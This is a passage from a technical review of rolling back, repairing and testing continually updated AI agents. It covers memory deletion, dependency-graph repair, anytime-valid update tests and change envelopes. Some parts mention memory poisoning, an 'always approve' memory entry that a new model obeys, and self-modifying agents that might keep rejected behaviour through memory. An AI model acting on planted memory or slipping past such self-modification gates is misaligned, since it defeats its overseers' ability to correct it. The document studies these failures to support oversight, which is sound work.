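Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on its current settings. Kokotovic's system with two resting values behaves this way, because a push can move the fast part from one value to the other, where it stays after the push ends. Tallam, who also devised the governance-load score, measures hysteresis in an AI agent with the ratio

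*H* = *D*(original, rolled back) / (*D*(original, changed) + ε)

Here *D* is the difference between two versions of the agent, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *H* is 0 if the rollback fully restores the original agent and about 1 if it has no effect.

In the first experiment, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini had a self-description with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one with instructions to be concise and decisive. The agent then received repeated requests for speed and few caveats, and chose what to store in its memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the memory. GPT-4.1 rated the agent's answers to five ambiguous work tasks, such as handling an odd-looking payment, on scales from 1 to 7.

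| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of them remained after the rollback, so the ratio is 3.4/5 = 0.68.

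The content of the memory may explain this. One user request told the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so an agent that kept answering briefly was following instructions. Tallam did not test an agent that received the same requests under the original self-description. Such an agent might have stored the same things and also scored 5.4, which would mean the edit itself had no lasting effect. Also, 7.0 is the highest possible score, so the edit's real effect may have been larger than 5 points and the true ratio lower.

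The second experiment used no judge. Tallam ran the four conditions on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three random seeds, which gave 240 responses. Tallam used an embedding model to measure how far each response was from the control response to the same task. The average ratio was 0.784 for GPT-4o mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The next table gives the average distances and the average lengths in characters.

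| Condition | GPT-4o mini: distance | GPT-4o mini: length | Claude Haiku: distance | Claude Haiku: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edit only | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Edit and memory | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Reverted | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem. This time, instead of letting the agent write its own memory, Tallam supplied a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks and identical for every self-description. The reverted agent therefore received the same input as an agent whose self-description nobody had edited. Its answers could differ from the control's because of the 50 extra items or ordinary variation between runs, which Tallam did not measure, but not because of the earlier edit.

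Response length is another confound. The 50 answers were short, and the reverted agents also wrote much shorter responses than the controls. A response a third as long leaves out content, which would probably change its embedding. Tallam nonetheless considers the embedding measure safe from this problem because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the numbers in an embedding.

Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of memory from that of any other change in context, because no condition both restored the self-description and cleared the memory. That condition would have a trivial result with these models, because they keep nothing between calls and restoring both texts would reproduce the original input exactly. The two experiments show that a partial rollback can fail, but they don't test a full one.

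Tallam has planned a study of 2,700 responses that adds this condition and another with neutral filler of the same length as the memory. No results appear to have been released by early December 2026.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, studied single conversations rather than multiple sessions and controlled for their length. A user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman compared how likely the model was to give that answer afterwards and in a clean conversation, using 14 combinations of seven open models and two sets of questions. Retractions, instructions to ignore the claim and requests to double-check each restored the clean behaviour in only two or three combinations. A neutral summary of the conversation restored it in 11, and deleting the exchange restored it in all 14. Deleting part of the exchange helped,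 but behaviour returned to the clean baseline only when no pressure from the user remained.

### What each rollback leaves behind

When the weights are frozen, a rollback therefore depends on finding all the text that carries the fault. Other layers have different leftovers.

| Layer | What a rollback can restore | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Core weights and adapters | The exact earlier parameters, from a saved checkpoint | Memories, files and training data from the bad version |
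| Prompts and harness | The exact earlier text and code | Memories from that period, and weights trained on its conversations |
| Memory | The whole store from a snapshot, or single entries | Skills and adapters made from the bad entries; after deletion of a single entry, summaries too |
| Retrieval | The earlier documents, index and settings | Memories and files that drew on the bad documents |
| Tools | The earlier version, if the provider kept it | Payments, messages and file changes |

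Undoing a change restores the earlier behaviour comparatively well when the change was to the weights. Restoring a checkpoint is also more reliable than training a fault away, which only partly worked in Shao and colleagues' tests. But if a vendor restores last month's checkpoint and then resumes training on this month's conversations, it will be training on the faulty version's output.

*ChronoMem* (2026) applies version control to memory, so a request in ordinary language can restore the whole store to an earlier state. Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine has a narrower feature that restores individual memories by revision number. Restoring the whole store removes all entries written after the snapshot, both bad and good.

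Deleting one entry avoids that loss and is sometimes enough. *Magnolia* (2026), a case study of a computational chemistry agent, reports that the agent repeated errors from its memory and that correcting the memory fixed its later behaviour without changing the model. The comparison covered only four tasks.

More often, copies of deleted information survive. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, had the memory system build a summary, and then deleted the original message. When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the exact code in about two thirds of cases, while a matched agent that had never received the code never gave it. In another test, the code survived only as parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them, and three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

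Recovery fell to zero when Saleh and colleagues also removed all summaries that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. This was an easy case, because each summary was a plain copy of its sources and the system had a complete list of them.

A deleted fact can also be inferred from records that were not derived from it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations in which other messages jointly implied them. They then deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it. A model that saw the remaining relevant records could still work out the secret 85% to 99% of the time. After a language model chose ten more messages to delete, the secret could still be worked out 39% to 76% of the time, although five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to protect any one secret. Similarly,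 if a bad rule is deleted but the experiences that led an agent to write it are still in memory, the agent may write it again.

Asking an agent to forget is even less reliable. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), such requests passed every check at most 1.5% of the time.

### One bad rule and its descendants

Suppose a customer-service agent, like the one in Shao and colleagues' simulation, draws the rule "refunds earn good ratings" from one unreasonable refund and stores it. An offline job combines the rule with several sound entries into a summary. The agent writes a refund skill (a reusable procedure) from the summary, and the company later trains an adapter on transcripts in which the agent used the skill.

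A dependency graph represents this history with an arrow from each item to everything made from it:

refund → rule → summary → skill → transcripts → adapter

Every item that the faulty one influenced, directly or through other items, may need repair. Deleting only the rule leaves the summary, the skill and the adapter in place. Restoring only the previous adapter leaves the skill in place, and the next training run will use the same transcripts.

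The company should first take all the affected items out of use and pause the jobs that write memories and training data. Otherwise an agent that still uses the old skill could write the rule again during the repair. It can then work through the graph in this order:

| Step | Item | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapter | Load the version from before the fault |
| 2 | Rule | Delete it, and mark the original refund as a mistake |
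| 3 | Memories written while the rule was in use | Remove those that depend on it |
| 4 | Summary | Rebuild it from the remaining entries |
| 5 | Skill | Rewrite it from the new summary, then test it |
| 6 | Transcripts | Remove the affected ones from the training data |
| 7 | New adapter | Train it on the remaining transcripts, then test it |

The order matters because a skill rewritten from the old summary would contain the rule again. The refund also has to be marked as a mistake, because the offline job could otherwise derive the same rule from it. These steps don't recover the money the agent has already paid out.

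### Tests of tracing and repair

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested a procedure of this kind on records of agents using tools and long-term memory. It withdraws every affected item, rebuilds items in order of dependence, and returns only those that pass validation. Because rebuilding takes resources, it chooses the set of items with the largest total of

*w*<sub>*i*</sub> − λ*c*<sub>*i*</sub>

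where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the value of an item, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the cost of rebuilding it and λ is the weight given to cost. It can't choose an item without its prerequisites. If λ is 1, for example, a skill worth 3 that costs 1 justifies rebuilding a summary that costs 1 and has no value of its own, because the total for the two is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in service. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the dependency graph is complete. But it did not return most of the withdrawn items to service. Among derived items in the tool-use records that it had not marked for outright removal, it returned 22.4% after a deletion and 45.1% after a correction. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6% and 48.8%.

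The repair also depends heavily on complete records, because one missing link near the start of a chain can hide everything after it. When Zhao, Dai and colleagues removed 1% of the links from the graph, 17.7% of affected items stayed in service, and the share rose to 61.8% when they removed 5%.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues also tested a LoRA adapter trained on data that later became invalid. The next table gives the share of later actions that used invalid information and a score for how well each repair suppressed the deleted examples in the adapter.

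| Repair | Actions using invalid information | Suppression in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Adapter only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Stored items only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

This is the most direct evidence that repairing one layer can leave a fault in another. Retraining the adapter without the invalid data raised suppression to 91.8%, but took 8.4 times as much computing time as adjusting the existing adapter.

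Complete records are hard to keep. A system can log which memories an agent read before it wrote a new one, but *MemShift* (2026) finds that this log only approximates what the new memory depends on. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), summaries that discard detail also destroy the history that a later repair would need. Recording the reasons for an entry is easier at the time the agent writes it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that an agent that did this made 37% fewer verification calls than one that checked everything, and was nearly as safe.

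Another approach is to design the memory so that deletion is exact. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes models whose memory consists of separate blocks. Deleting a block leaves the memory as it would be if the model had never stored the block, but doesn't undo anything the model has already written elsewhere.

A repair also has to keep what was sound. In *MemSecBench* (2026), agents removed the harmful memory in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases but met the test for preserving good memories in only 62.5%. *memorywire* (2026) uses a score that covers both goals and whether the fault returns:

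recovery = [2*EU*/(*E* + *U*)] × *R*

A repair's score depends on the share of bad entries removed (*E*), the share of usefulness kept (*U*) and resistance to the fault's return (*R*). Wiping the memory scores zero because *U* is zero. A repair with *E* = 0.9 and *U* = 0.6 scores 0.72 if the fault never returns. Every automatic method that did not wipe the memory failed on bad instructions embedded in otherwise true entries, so *memorywire* sets those entries aside for a person to review.

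A company can test a change to a skill or instruction file before making it permanent. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent propose rules for itself but kept a rule only if it fixed a recorded failure without making other recorded cases noticeably worse. Of 383 rules that failed this test, 211 had fixed the original failure but harmed something that used to work. The harness also retests all the accepted rules together. But a rule is active during its trial, and the design doesn't guard against an agent that preserves the behaviour in some other way. For example, a memory the agent writes during the trial could outlast a rejected rule.

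### Whether the fault comes back

A fault can seem fixed and then return when the agent is used again. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, traced the effects of known bad memories through 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Their method deleted the bad memories and redid only the steps that depended on them. It corrected the agent's answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 40.7% for wiping the memory and 34.0% for deleting every memory the agent had retrieved.

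When the last request was repeated with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected cases failed again. Redoing nearly every step reduced this to 7.1%, but took about 24 model calls per case instead of six. Even after a complete wipe, 19.7% of corrected cases failed again, so some failures probably reflect missing information or chance rather than a remaining fault.

The study also tests the handling of derived memories less well than its design suggests. The method judged that 141 of 143 derived memories had independent support, and it removed none of them. Its success therefore came mainly from deleting bad memories that Wang, Yu and colleagues had already identified for it, and from redoing the steps that used them.

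Repeating a request once doesn't show what happens when the agent starts learning again. Chen and colleagues find little evidence on this, or on repairing descendants in general. They point out that proving recovery requires covering the places where the fault could become active again, while one successful route is enough to prove an attack.

A small experiment with groups of agents suggests how long such a test may need to run. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) tried three remedies, four times each, on groups that adversaries had captured. Every group recovered within nine rounds, but all four groups given the "remove" remedy relapsed between rounds 48 and 56. None relapsed with the other two remedies, though those runs ended after 55 and 60 rounds. A test that stopped at round 40 would have counted all 12 groups as recovered.

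### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would start with identical agents, each with a memory, a set of skills and an adapter. The researchers would introduce the same bad change into most of them, let it spread through ordinary use, and then treat the agents differently.

| Agent | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Never exposed, two copies | None; the difference between the copies measures ordinary variation |
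| Exposed, no repair | None |
| Exposed, one layer restored | Undo only the original change |
| Exposed, descendants repaired | Undo the change and repair everything traced to it |
| Exposed, full rollback | Restore every layer from before the change |

All the agents would then resume learning on the same tasks, and the researchers would test them regularly for much longer than the fault originally took to appear. They would use neutral filler to keep the agents' memories the same length. They would need many runs of each treatment, both with frozen weights and with an adapter that keeps training.

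If undoing the original change were enough to make the affected agents behave like those never exposed to it, companies could govern fast layers one at a time. If all the change's descendants also had to be repaired, companies could still govern those layers, but only with nearly complete records. If only a full rollback worked, the fault would be spreading in ways the records miss, which would support the view that coupling is the main difficulty.

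The fault might also return after a full rollback and appear in the agents that never had the bad change. In that case, something in the tasks or the reward would be causing it, as with Composer's excessive questions, and the company would have to change that instead.

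## How much testing each change needs and how often

Whether a company has repaired a fault or released an update, it has to test the result, and a short calculation gives the minimum number of tests. Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of requests, and a tester tries *n* requests drawn independently from real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough clean trials to satisfy

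(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

which works out at roughly 3/*p*. The last two columns of the table multiply this number by two releases a year and by the 1,752 updates a year that a five-hour cycle like Cursor's would produce.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials per version | Trials a year, two releases | Trials a year, one update every five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 118 | About 103,000 |
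| 1% | 299 | 598 | About 524,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 | About 5.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 60,000 | Over 52 million |

Software can run 103,000 trials a year without much trouble, but running 52 million is much harder because a person or program also has to judge whether each answer was a failure.

These are minimum figures. A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs 93 trials instead of 59, or about 47,000 instead of 30,000. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 requests, which is ten times better than the strictest standard in the table, would fail at least once in 30,000 trials about a quarter of the time. The trials also have to be independent, so 59 rewordings of the same question provide much less evidence than 59 independent trials.

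### Testing the rule that writes memory

Per-user memory produces far more versions than any release schedule. If a service has a million users whose memories change daily, testing each new version 59 times, just enough to rule out a 5% failure rate, would take 59 million trials a day.

Testing a random sample of users takes less work, but it estimates the overall failure rate and can miss individual memories that cause failures. One clean trial from each of 59 random users indicates that the failure rate across all users is below 5%. But if one memory in 1,000 makes the assistant fail every time, that sample has a 94% chance of missing every such memory. A tester would need 2,995 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

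The realistic option is to test the rule that writes and reads memory. A rule might allow only the user's own statements to become preferences, delete entries after 30 days without use, and keep memory from authorising payments. Testers can feed it thousands of invented histories, some hostile, and check whether an instruction from a web page is ever stored as a preference. Their findings also apply to memories they have never seen, as long as the same rule wrote them and the invented histories resemble real ones.

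If a language model applies the rule, new weights can change how the rule works while its text stays the same, and the testers have to start again. Ordinary software avoids this problem but can enforce only the simpler parts of the rule. Neither method reliably catches a harmful conclusion drawn from permitted entries, such as the customer-service agent's belief that refunds earn good ratings.

### How far a system drifts between tests

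How often to test depends on how fast the system drifts. Let *r* be the drift per day, *T* the number of days between tests, and *D* the delay between running a test and putting a repair into effect. If *m* is the smallest drift that the test can detect, then the drift before a repair can reach

*m* + *r*(*T* + *D*)

In the worst case, drift passes *m* just after a test and goes unnoticed until the next one. Suppose an assistant's refusal rate for harmful requests falls by 0.2 percentage points a day, a weekly test can detect a drop of two points (*m* = 2), and a repair takes three days. The total drop can reach 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 points. Daily testing would reduce this to 2.8, but more frequent testing could not bring it below 2.6. Reducing it further would require faster repairs or a larger test, and halving *m* takes about four times as many trials.

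The formula assumes that behaviour drifts steadily, but the customer-service agent changed abruptly after one refund. When a change is that sudden, frequent tests limit how long users are exposed to the behaviour but not how bad it gets. The formula also assumes that the test measures whatever is drifting, and OpenAI's tests for GPT-4o did not do this.

### Comparing the old version with the new

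Testers who still have the old version can save a great deal of work by running both versions on the same requests and ignoring those where the answers match, because the update made no difference there.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns this into a formal procedure. Let ρ be the share of requests on which the two versions disagree and Δ the rise in the error rate. Then

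|Δ| ≤ ρ

If the versions disagree on at most 0.5% of requests and the company tolerates a rise of 1 percentage point in the error rate, it can approve the update without checking any answers. Otherwise, people label a sample drawn only from the disagreements. For a disagreement rate ρ and a tolerance ε, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for a tester who labels ordinary traffic. When ρ is 10%, labeling only disagreements takes about a tenth as many labels.

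In tests on 785 pairs of old and new models, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. When the procedure did need labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything. The experiments also suggest that engineers shouldn't guess which updates are harmless. Storing a model's weights at lower precision barely affected accuracy, but halving the rank of the weights, another efficiency measure, typically lowered it by 14 percentage points.

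The basic procedure requires that software can check whether two answers are the same, so it suits classification but not open-ended chat. The largest language model in the tests had 1.4 billion parameters. The guarantee also fails if a team chooses what to label based on how the answers turned out, for example by labeling requests because users complained about them.

Another way to save labels is to let a language model judge the answers. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses such a judge to guide the labelling but not replace it. It cites a result that correcting for the judge's errors saves at most half the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test. A company testing its newest model will often face this limit, since it may have no better model to use as a judge.

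Before-and-after tests suit other layers too. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of tests automatically after any change to the model version, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking, and after major changes to the documents. Balachandran objects to fixed test sets because they don't reflect current traffic and become less informative with repeated use, as developers gradually tune the system to pass them.

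### Why repeated checking misleads

A team that watches results arrive will want to stop as soon as they look good. But an ordinary 95% test is valid for only one look at a sample whose size the team chose in advance, and each extra look gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated updates whose rate of unwanted changes was exactly 2%, the most the test was supposed to allow. When they recomputed a standard bound after every five samples, the test wrongly approved 33% of the updates instead of the intended 5%.

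An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often someone checks the results. One way to build such a test is to have the tester start with one unit of imaginary money and bet, sample by sample, against the hypothesis that the update is bad. If the update is bad, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most one in 20. A tester who reaches 20 units can therefore stop and approve the update with 95% confidence.

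Suppose the hypothesis is that the update changes at least 2% of the decisions it should leave alone. A tester who bets everything on "no change" multiplies the money by 1/0.98 with each unchanged decision and reaches 20 units after 149 of them, but loses everything if a single decision changes. Usama and Qadir spread the stake over several possible rates of change, so their test can survive a few changes but needs 172 samples instead of 149 to approve a perfect update. A more flexible version, which doesn't require choosing the 2% limit in advance, needs 451. In the simulation, these two tests wrongly approved 3.3% and 0.05% of the bad updates, respectively.

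### Declared change envelopes

A useful update is meant to change some decisions, so a limit on total change would reject it. Usama and Qadir instead have the developer declare in advance the region of inputs where decisions will change, called the change envelope. Some regulators have begun to accept this kind of promise. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the envelope's definition, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the definition later. Otherwise, a developer could train the model first, see where its behaviour had changed, and declare that region.

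Leakage is the share of decisions outside the envelope that change after the update. Measuring it requires the old and new models and some traffic, but no labels. Changes count whether they are good or bad, so a corrected legal answer is leakage if the developer declared a medical update.

In one experiment, Usama and Qadir trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical questions and declared medical questions to be the envelope. These made up 18.4% of the test traffic, which consisted of multiple-choice and classification questions. The update changed 22.1% of decisions inside the envelope and 9.9% outside it. Because most of the traffic fell outside the envelope, only about a third of the changed decisions were medical. An accuracy test would have missed the changes outside the envelope, because accuracy there rose by 1.1 points even though 7.7% of the decisions switched between right and wrong.

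Across the medical, legal and policy updates the researchers trained with LoRA, only 7% to 36% of changed decisions fell inside the declared envelope. The lowest figures came from an update meant to teach the model to file science and technology news under business. The training questions always listed business as option C and science as option D, so the model partly learned to prefer C. More than 80% of the decisions that changed outside the envelope moved to C. Shuffling the options during training cut leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen. As in other cases, narrow fine-tuning had wide side effects, but here the researchers could find the reason.

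Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models on inputs outside the envelope, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Part of this relationship can be proved. An update can change a decision only if the KL divergence is at least *g*²/2, where *g* is the gap between the old model's probabilities for its two most likely options. Updates therefore tend to change decisions where those two probabilities were close.

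This suggests a remedy, which Usama and Qadir call anchoring. The training objective becomes

task loss + β × KL(old model ‖ new model)

where the second term is an average over unlabelled prompts in the format that the product uses, and β sets its weight. With anchoring, leakage on Qwen fell from 21.8% to 1.6% for the news update and from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical one. No ordinary LoRA update qualified for a certificate of at most 5% leakage. Most anchored updates did, after a few hundred to a few thousand samples. In a final check on unused data, 12 of 13 anchored candidates of other kinds and sizes qualified too. The price was part of the medical improvement on Qwen, which was small to begin with.

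A certificate of 5% is an average, so it can hide a change concentrated in one group of inputs. One anchored update that taught the model false facts leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the decisions on closely related statements about other subjects. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for each group of inputs that matters, and warn against reading "certified" as "safe".

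### When noise hides the change

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. Processing requests in different batches slightly changes the rounding of the model's internal numbers, which can change the answer when the options are nearly tied. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor, and a test that counts changed answers can't certify a rate of change below it.

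| Output | Changed by re-batching the same model |
|---|---|
| Choice of a letter | 0.4–1.2% |
| Final answer to a mathematics problem | 4.0–6.8% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% |
| Substance of an open-ended chat response | 11–21% |

In a long response, one different word can change everything after it. On Qwen, re-batching changed the substance of 21.4% of chat responses, the anchored medical update changed 24.3%, and the ordinary medical update changed 42.2%. Anchoring helped, but no chat update qualified for a certificate, even at 10%. These figures depend on a language model's judgement of whether the substance changed, which Usama and Qadir did not check against human judgement.

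This leaves a gap for general-purpose assistants, whose main output is open-ended text. A company could partly close this gap by running the model so that it gives identical results in any batch, or by certifying only the change beyond the noise. It could also test narrower decisions, such as whether the assistant refuses a request, where the noise floor was at most 1%.

### Certifying a reused memory

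A system can check directly whether some memories still work. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studied memories that replace several steps of reasoning with one, such as a stored table that answers a question that would otherwise take three look-ups. Such a memory saves work until one of the underlying facts changes, and then it keeps giving the old answer.

Many agents decide whether to trust a memory by counting its successes and failures. After a long run of successes, an agent can keep trusting a memory that has become unreliable. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a change raises a memory's failure rate from 5% to 25%, one failure should count as much as about seven successes. In tests with five language models, systems that weighted successes and failures equally were still using about half of the outdated memories at the end, compared with 2% for a system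 that weighted them properly.

In their own procedure, the model at first keeps answering by full reasoning while a betting test compares its answers with each memory's on the same questions. The system starts using a memory only when the test shows that it is worth using. Whenever a notice arrives that the relevant facts have changed, the test restarts without the old evidence. With an allowed error of 5%, the procedure made no false certifications in the 5,779 periods in which one could have occurred. If errors in matching questions to memories also count, the system trusted a bad memory in 0.26% of periods.

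The restarts depend on someone announcing the changes. When every change was announced, the system gave no outdated answers. The next table shows how many outdated answers it gave per 10,000 questions when some changes went unannounced, and how much a detector for rising failures made up for the missing announcements.

| Changes announced | Notices alone | Notices and detector |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
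| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

If a system waits for evidence before trusting a memory, rarely used memories may never become useful. Suppose the system must check 30 uses of a memory before trusting it, it checks one use in ten, and the facts change every 30 days on average. A memory used 100 times a day will be trusted for about 90% of its uses. That share falls to 37% at ten uses a day and to almost nothing at one use a day, because the facts nearly always change first. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method with a very low error rate can do much better if it judges each memory only by that memory's own results.

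Most entries in a personal assistant's memory are probably rarely used. The procedure also needs a way to check answers exactly, such as a database or a software test, and no such check exists for a memory like "this user prefers short replies". It works well for a coding agent's stored programs but poorly for the memories that worry people most.

### A safe region for the weights

Another approach is to work out in advance which updates would be acceptable. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) give every weight a permitted range, and together these ranges form a box around the current model. They calculate the worst possible performance of any model in the box on a given task. If that is acceptable, the developer can train on any data with any method, as long as the final weights are in the box. If training moves the weights outside the box,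 the developer moves them back to its edge, much as projection keeps an adaptive controller's gains within limits.

The calculation passes ranges through the network layer by layer. If an input is 2 and a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the result lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Another weight with the same range widens this to between 1.62 and 2.42. In a real network, the calculation also leaves out many effects that would cancel each other out, so the ranges soon become much wider than the true ones. For a deep network, the box may then have to be so small that the early layers can hardly change.

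Because the developer can test only a sample of the task, the measured error has to be below the limit by a margin. With 1,000 test examples and 95% confidence, that margin is about 3.9 percentage points. When the model has to preserve its performance on several tasks, each weight must stay within the range allowed for every task, which leaves less room for each new update.

The method worked on small image classifiers. Its language tests, on hate speech and sentiment, trained only one final layer on top of a frozen language model. Nobody has shown that it can give a useful guarantee for all the weights of a chat model.

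### A gate on rules that agents write

Text layers have no such box, so a company has to try out each change. Tayebati and colleagues tested rules that agents wrote for themselves. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness accepted 1,244. Each replay test used at most three earlier failures and two cases that had previously worked. If a rule harmed 5% of the cases that used to work, testing two of them at random would reveal the harm only about 10% of the time.

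For one set of terminal tasks, replay would have required rebuilding the whole environment, so the harness instead monitored the first three sessions after each rule took effect. It rejected no rules for these tasks.

In one of five runs with detailed records, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Although every rule had passed its own test, the agent's advantage over an unmodified agent fell from 0.017 to −0.016 on a 0-to-1 scoring scale. The regular retest of all the rules together missed this decline because it flagged only drops of at least 0.05 on a stored case, and the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. The harness also raised costs by 72% and made runs about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

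*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a stricter gate for an agent with a frozen model, a small adapter that changes every round and a harness that changes less often. Every change must pass an anytime-valid test and use up part of one fixed error budget. In the live coding experiments, however, Sengupta left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long. Sengupta also notes that the proofs of the usual guarantees assume data from outside the system. They don't cover an agent that generates its own test data, although the guarantees may still hold.

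### How the layers compare

A given standard requires the same number of trials per version in every layer. The layers differ in how many versions need testing, how much a trial costs, whether the old version is still available for comparison, and how much the results vary by chance.

| Layer | Versions to test | Cost of a trial | Comparison with the old version | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core weights | A few a year, or up to 1,752 | One request to each model, plus labels for disagreements | Easy if the vendor kept both checkpoints | About 1% for simple choices, 11–21% for chat |
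| Adapters | One for each pairing with a base model | As for core weights | Easy if the record of the base model is correct | As for core weights |
| Prompts and harness | One for each edit, under each model in use | Often a whole task | Easy to restore the text, sometimes hard to replay the task | Higher when tasks have many steps |
| Tools | One for each version, plus unannounced changes | A safe copy of whatever the tool acts on | Often impossible if an outside provider made the change | Answers also change with the outside world |
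| Retrieval | One for each state of the index | One search and one answer | Easy with a saved index and settings | Almost none in the search, the usual amount in the answer |
| Memory | One for each user after each write | One request, but for every user | Possible with snapshots, one user at a time | The usual amount, with few uses per entry to average it out |

Core weights are relatively easy to test when a vendor updates them a few times a year, because it can run 30,000 trials on each release and still has the old checkpoint available. Much of that advantage disappears if the weights update every five hours. A single test of memory takes little effort, but it is impossible to test memory everywhere it is used.

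### Combining certificates over time

Certificates for successive updates of the same layer can be combined, but the combined limit gets weaker with each update. If a decision differs between the first model and the latest, at least one update in between must have changed it. Usama and Qadir therefore add up the leakage of each update to limit the total change outside all the declared envelopes. At 5% per update, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer rules anything out, which takes just over four days on a five-hour cycle.

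Comparing the latest model directly with the first gives a more accurate limit on the total change than adding up the certificates for each update. After four anchored updates to Qwen, the actual change outside the envelopes was 4.3%. The direct comparison gave a limit of 5.2%, while adding up the certificates gave 12.0%. A company would also use direct comparison to catch a slow slide like Composer's, which might not show up in any single small step.

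The chance of a wrong approval adds up as well. With a 5% error rate per test and 1,752 updates, all of them slightly worse than the standard allows, about 88 would pass in a year. To keep the chance of even one wrong approval below 5%, a company can give update number *k* an error allowance of

0.05 × 6/(π²*k*²)

These allowances total no more than 5%, however many updates follow. The number of trials needed grows slowly. To rule out a 5% failure rate, the first update would need 69 trials without a failure and the 1,752nd would need 360. Each test should use fresh traffic, because a company that keeps choosing between models on the same data will gradually select the ones that happen to do well on it.

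None of this prevents a gradual decline in which each update's loss stays within the tolerance. An update that passes at a tolerance of 1 percentage point may be 0.9 points worse, and 20 such updates could add up to a loss of 18 points even if every verdict is correct. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Balachandran's method controls the number of false verdicts over a whole sequence, but preventing the accumulated loss requires comparing each update with a fixed earlier version.

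### Why certificates may not combine across layers

Suppose one team tests new weights with the old memory and finds that 2% of decisions change, and another team tests a new memory with the old weights and also finds 2%. The two changes together could still affect more than 4% of decisions, because nobody has tested the new weights with the new memory.

The old model might have ignored a memory entry that begins "always approve", while the new one follows it. Adding the entry to the old model, or switching to the new model without the entry, would change almost nothing, but doing both could change every decision.

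The sum is valid if the second team tests its change on top of the first:

old weights, old memory → new weights, old memory → new weights, new memory

If two successive updates each change at most 2% of decisions on the same traffic, together they change at most 4%. The certified limits can therefore be added along the sequence of versions the company deployed. Testing each update separately against the old system doesn't establish a limit on their combined effect.

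The record therefore needs more than a count of updates. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) show that the number of updates of each kind determines a model's final state only if the order of the updates doesn't affect the result. They also assigned four update frequencies to four groups of layers inside a 760-million-parameter model, in all 24 possible ways. The total number of updates was the same each time, but accuracy on a retrieval task ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%.

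A company with five model versions in use, four system prompts and six sets of tools has 120 combinations to consider, a large but possibly manageable number. Once each user has a separate memory, the system no longer has a single sequence of versions. A weight release is then a different change for every user, because it moves each user's existing memory from the old model to the new one. The company can test a sample of these changes before the release, but the memories will have changed again by the time it finishes.

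## Which changes should require a new approval

No company can test every combination of weights, prompts, tools and memories, so some changes have to go ahead under an earlier approval. A company or regulator has three main ways to decide which ones: freeze the system and approve every change, approve a plan of permitted changes in advance, or let changes proceed and renew only the evidence they affect.

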